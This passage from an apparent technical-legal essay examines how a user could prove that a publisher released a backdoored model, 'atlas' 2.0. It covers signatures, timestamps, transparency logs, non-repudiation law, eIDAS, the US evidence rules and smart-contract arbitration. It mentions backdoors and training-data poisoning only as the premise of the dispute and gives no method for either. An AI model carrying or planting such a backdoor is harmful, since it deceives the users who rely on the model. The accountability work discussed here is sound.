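| Hash the user's files and rebuild the root | The user has the file that this root commits to | The arbiter can't tell which file the complaint is about |
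| Verify the signature on the statement | Someone with the private key signed this root as `atlas` 2.0 | The user has a bare digest that anyone could have computed |
| Connect the key to the publisher | The key was the publisher's | The user has a case against an unknown key holder |
| Verify the timestamp on the signature | The signature existed by 3 March | A thief could have signed later and backdated the statement |
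| Check the log proof and search the log for `atlas` 2.0 | The statement was public, and this log has no other root for that version | The publisher may have given other people a different root |
| Run the model with the backdoor's trigger | The committed file misbehaves as the user says | The user has shown who signed the file, but not that anything is wrong with it |

If the first check fails, the user has no case against the publisher over those bytes. If the user has lost the file, any other copy with the same root can replace it, because the commitment is binding. But the user then needs separate evidence that they ran that file.

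If every check succeeds, the arbiter has strong evidence that somebody used the publisher's key to commit to a backdoored model by 3 March. That evidence doesn't show who planted the backdoor or whether the publisher knew about it. A contractor could have poisoned the training data. Whether the publisher has to pay also depends on the licence and the law about defective products.

The publisher can still claim that it didn't authorize the signature. If it says a thief took the key in June, the timestamp disproves this because the signature already existed by then. But if it says the theft happened in February, before the timestamp, the arbiter has to look at the publisher's own records, which the publisher could have altered.

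Brömme (2026), in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, proposes a simple measure of how complete such records are:

C = M / N,

where N is the number of events that should be on record and M is the number that are. Suppose the transparency log contains 40 statements signed with the publisher's key, but the publisher's internal signing log lists only 39 and omits `atlas` 2.0. Then C = 39/40, or 97.5%. The gap is what a theft would leave, but a dishonest publisher could have produced it by deleting one line. Brömme warns against taking N from the records under test. Judged by its own log alone, the publisher would score 39 out of 39.

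The publisher may instead say that an employee signed without permission. A recorded approval from the release manager would be good evidence against this. But the signature doesn't establish the approver's identity and role, the limits of their authority or which version of the company's policy applied, and Brömme points out that somebody still has to verify these.

### Technical and legal non-repudiation

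Verifying the signature provides what Shirey calls technical non-repudiation. The arguments about theft and permission concern legal non-repudiation, where the court must decide whether a person used the key and had authority to bind the publisher.

*Non-repudiation in the digital environment* (McCullagh and Caelli, 2000) argues that cryptographers' definitions of non-repudiation have confused lawmakers. Under common law, people can always deny a signature, either by claiming that it is forged or by claiming that it is genuine but was obtained by fraud or pressure. If they claim forgery, the party relying on the signature must prove that it is genuine, on the balance of probabilities in a civil case and beyond reasonable doubt in a criminal one.

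Some technical definitions of non-repudiation reverse the burden of proof. If the signature verifies, the owner of the key has to prove that someone else made it, and on the strictest definitions the owner may not deny it at all. McCullagh and Caelli object that a malicious program can copy a private key from a computer without the owner noticing, so the owner would have to prove a theft that left no trace. They also note that the law's traditional protection against false denials is a witness who watches the signing. A certificate authority only vouches for the key, usually before the signing, and doesn't know how anyone uses it.

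They mainly criticize Article 13 of a United Nations model law on electronic commerce, which they read as putting the burden on the alleged signer. They prefer Australia's 1999 statute, under which a message binds its apparent sender only if that person sent or authorized it. They also criticize the "nonrepudiation" setting in digital certificates, a single bit that a certificate authority can switch on. Slaw's *The Myth of Non-Repudiation* (2012) attributes the idea that a signer can't deny a signature to some engineers and to signature vendors' marketing staff.

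The usual reply is that non-repudiation is a security service that produces evidence, and that a valid signature is strong evidence but open to challenge. A participant in the 2001 mailing-list discussion *crypto flaw in secure mail standards* defended the term in this way, while conceding that it isn't a legal concept in itself. In the same discussion, Broiles (2001), in *non-repudiation, was Re*, complained that its supporters couldn't say what legal effect it was supposed to have. He listed three possibilities, which would lead to different results in the user's case:

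- With a *permissible inference*, the arbiter may conclude from the valid signature that the publisher signed, but doesn't have to.
- With a *rebuttable presumption*, the arbiter must conclude this unless the publisher produces enough evidence against it.
- With an *irrebuttable presumption*, the publisher loses even if it can prove that a thief had the key.

An irrebuttable presumption would be unjust to victims of key theft. But a rebuttable presumption seems reasonable for a company that releases models, because the company chose how to store its key and has the access records, while the user could never prove that nobody stole the key. The argument is weaker against a lone researcher who kept a key on a laptop.

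McCullagh and Caelli object more fundamentally that neither rule about the burden works well if nobody can trust the computer that made the signature. The publisher of a model can reduce this problem by keeping the key in a hardware device that won't export it, and by requiring two employees to check the digest and approve each signature, so that the second acts as a witness. A pipeline that signs automatically has no witness, so its operator should at least keep the records of each run somewhere the pipeline can't change them.

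### The evidence tokens of ISO/IEC 13888

ISO/IEC's *Information security — Non-repudiation — Part 3* (2020) specifies signed records, called tokens, for four events. The sender makes a token of *origin* and the recipient makes a token of *delivery*. If a trusted intermediary carries the message, it makes a token of *submission* when it accepts the message and a token of *transport* after delivering it.

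In the running example, an origin token could contain the publisher's identity, the release date, the token's date, a flag meaning "origin", and the Merkle root with the name of the hash function. It would also identify the non-repudiation policy, the set of rules the parties have accepted for creating and judging evidence. The statement described earlier, with its format version, name and role, has no field for this policy. Adding one would show the arbiter which verification rules and reporting period the publisher had accepted when it signed.

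The standard requires more than most model releases provide. The signer must have a certificate, so a researcher who publishes under a bare key doesn't meet it. One of the parties must also use a timestamping service or a *time-marking* service, which records a hash before a certain time. A transparency log or a blockchain might qualify as time-marking. However, the standard requires everyone involved to trust any third party that takes part, and the parties in a decentralized setting may be unable to agree on whom to trust.

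A token that meets the standard has no automatic legal effect. Its weight depends on the policy and on local law.

### Presumptions in European Union law

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* (eIDAS, 2014) gives legal effect to certain evidence, and a 2024 amendment extended it to electronic archives and ledgers. The strongest effects apply only to "qualified" services, whose providers are approved and supervised by a public authority.

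| Qualified service | Legal effect | What it would mean for `atlas` 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Signature of a person | The same as a handwritten signature | An employee's signature counts as if it were on paper |
| Seal of a company | A court presumes that the data are intact and their stated origin is correct | A court presumes that the statement came from the publisher |
| Timestamp | A court presumes that the time is accurate and the data are intact | A court presumes that the signature existed on 3 March |
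| Ledger | A court presumes that the records are intact and in the right order | A court presumes that the publisher's entry came before a rival's |
| Archive | A court presumes integrity and origin while the archive holds the data | A court presumes that the stored file hasn't changed |
| Registered delivery | A court presumes that the named sender sent the data and the named recipient received them, at the stated times | A host can't easily deny receiving the model |

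Under the regulation, only a human being can sign, while companies and other organizations use seals. The presumption of origin applies to seals. A qualified signature is equivalent to a handwritten one, but the regulation adds no presumption about who made it, so national law determines what happens if the alleged signer denies it. A company that wants to give users the strongest evidence should therefore seal its release statement. The regulation does not expressly make any of its presumptions conclusive, so the publisher could still try to prove that its key was stolen.

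A presumption about the sealed statement doesn't automatically cover the 14 GB file, so the court still has to hash the file and compare the result with the root in the statement. The court also presumes only that the publisher made the claims in the statement, not that they are true.

Most of the methods that model publishers use today wouldn't qualify. An ordinary Sigstore signature doesn't rely on a qualified certificate. One or more qualified providers must create and manage a qualified ledger, and Bitcoin has none. According to *eIDAS*, a guide from the identity company iGrant.io, a separate 2025 regulation sets the technical standards for qualified ledgers. The European Union rules also exclude services that a fixed group uses only among its members, such as a private ledger run by the eight companies that trained a model together.

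A court cannot reject a signature, seal, timestamp or ledger as evidence solely because it is electronic or isn't qualified. The user can therefore present a Sigstore signature and a Bitcoin anchor, but has to persuade the court that they are reliable, perhaps with an expert witness.

The regulation also requires a qualified provider to publish a certificate's revocation within 24 hours of the publisher's request, and the revocation takes effect on publication. Until then the certificate is still valid, and someone who stole the publisher's key could use it to sign another model. The parties' policy should set out who bears that risk.

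### The US Federal Rules of Evidence

The U.S. Federal Rules of Evidence govern whether evidence is admitted. Rule 901 requires a party to produce enough evidence "to support a finding that the item is what the proponent claims it is" (U.S. Congress edition, including changes up to December 2024). A witness normally provides this evidence, but two additions to Rule 902, in force since December 2017, let a qualified person provide it in a written certificate instead.

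Under Rule 902(14), which covers data copied from a device or file, the user's expert could certify that the court's copy has the same SHA-256 digest as the file on the user's disk. According to the committee notes in the U.S. Courts' *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence*, matching hashes are reliable evidence of an exact duplicate, but a defendant can accept that a copy of a hard drive is exact and still deny having put the data there. Similarly, the publisher could accept that the court has an exact copy of the user's file and still deny having released that file.

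Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic process that gives accurate results. The user could rely on it for a timestamp token, a log entry or the report of a verification program. The rule's notes give the example of a web page containing a defamatory statement. A certificate can establish that a printout of the page is authentic, but the defendant may still argue that someone else posted the statement. A publisher could raise the same objection to a saved copy of its download page.

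Neither rule presumes that the publisher made or approved the model. Once the evidence is admitted, the judge or jury decides how much the signature and the timestamp prove. The user must also give the other side written notice before the trial and make the record available for inspection.

A certificate stating only that "verification succeeded" may not be enough. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a 2026 essay in the *Texas Law Review*'s online edition, examined 19 federal opinions from 2020 to 2026 that discuss how to authenticate the results of a process or system. The evidence was admissible or potentially admissible in 12 cases. In one of the others, a court in Mississippi refused to treat data from a delivery truck as self-authenticating because the certificates did not include any information about the system's accuracy. The user's expert should therefore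 name the version of the program, explain how it works and describe how they tested it, for example by changing one byte of the model and confirming that verification failed.

A separate rule might one day apply if the user found the backdoor with an AI tool and wants to present the tool's finding without an expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has redrafted its proposed Rule 707 on AI-generated evidence but isn't yet recommending it (Furman 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). The *Texas Law Review* essay gives December 2029 as the earliest the rule could take effect, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are moving towards shelving the project. The committee's report proposes no change to Rules 902(13) and (14).

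These rules apply in federal courts. States have their own rules, though some follow the federal text, as the Arkansas Supreme Court's *In re Amendments to Rule 902 of the Arkansas Rules of Evidence* (2026) does. A private panel can use whatever rules the parties have chosen, so a contract for a model can state that a valid signature with a timestamp creates a rebuttable presumption.

### Arbitration by smart contract

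A smart contract can decide some disputes without a court or a panel. Suppose the publisher locks a deposit of $50,000 in a contract that promises half of it to anyone who proves that the publisher signed two different roots for the same version. The challenger submits two statements, s₁ and s₂, with their signatures. The contract pays if

Verify(pk, s₁, σ₁) and Verify(pk, s₂, σ₂) both accept, and root₁ ≠ root₂,

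and if the two statements have the same name, version, role and format. It needs only a few hundred bytes of data, and it works against a pseudonymous publisher too.

A contract can also check that a small piece of a model belongs under a signed root or that a host missed a deadline. If the blockchain supports the necessary arithmetic, the contract can check that a zero-knowledge proof is valid. It can't load a 14 GB model and test it for a backdoor, so it needs a committee or a dispute procedure like TAO's for that.

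Theft is harder to deal with, because a thief who has the publisher's key can sign a second root for `atlas` 2.0, submit both statements and collect $25,000. The contract receives the same data as if the publisher had cheated, so no improvement to the formula can distinguish the two cases. Server records, testimony and perhaps a police report could distinguish them. Somebody could put hashes of these documents on the blockchain, but the contract can't verify that the documents are truthful.

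A rule that ignores signatures made after the publisher revokes its key helps only if the publisher notices in time that the key was stolen. The rule must also use the time when the blockchain recorded each signature, not the date in the statement. If the contract let a revocation take effect from a time before the publisher reported the theft, a dishonest publisher could use one to cancel its own commitments.

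Coercion leaves even less for a contract to check. If someone threatens the employee who holds the key, their signature is as valid as a voluntary one. A court, however, can hear the employee and refuse to hold the publisher to the statement. Requiring signatures from three of five people in different places would make both theft and coercion harder, but the contract still couldn't detect either.

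The parties can combine the two kinds of arbitration. For example, the contract might freeze the deposit for 30 days after a challenge, and three members of a five-person panel could sign an order during that time to cancel the payment. The panel can hear the publisher's account of the theft, and the contract carries out the panel's decision. But the parties have to trust the panel, because three corrupt members could protect a cheating publisher.

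Without such a delay, a mistake is hard to undo. A court that later accepts the publisher's story usually can't reverse the payment on the blockchain, but it can order the challenger to return the money if someone can identify the challenger.
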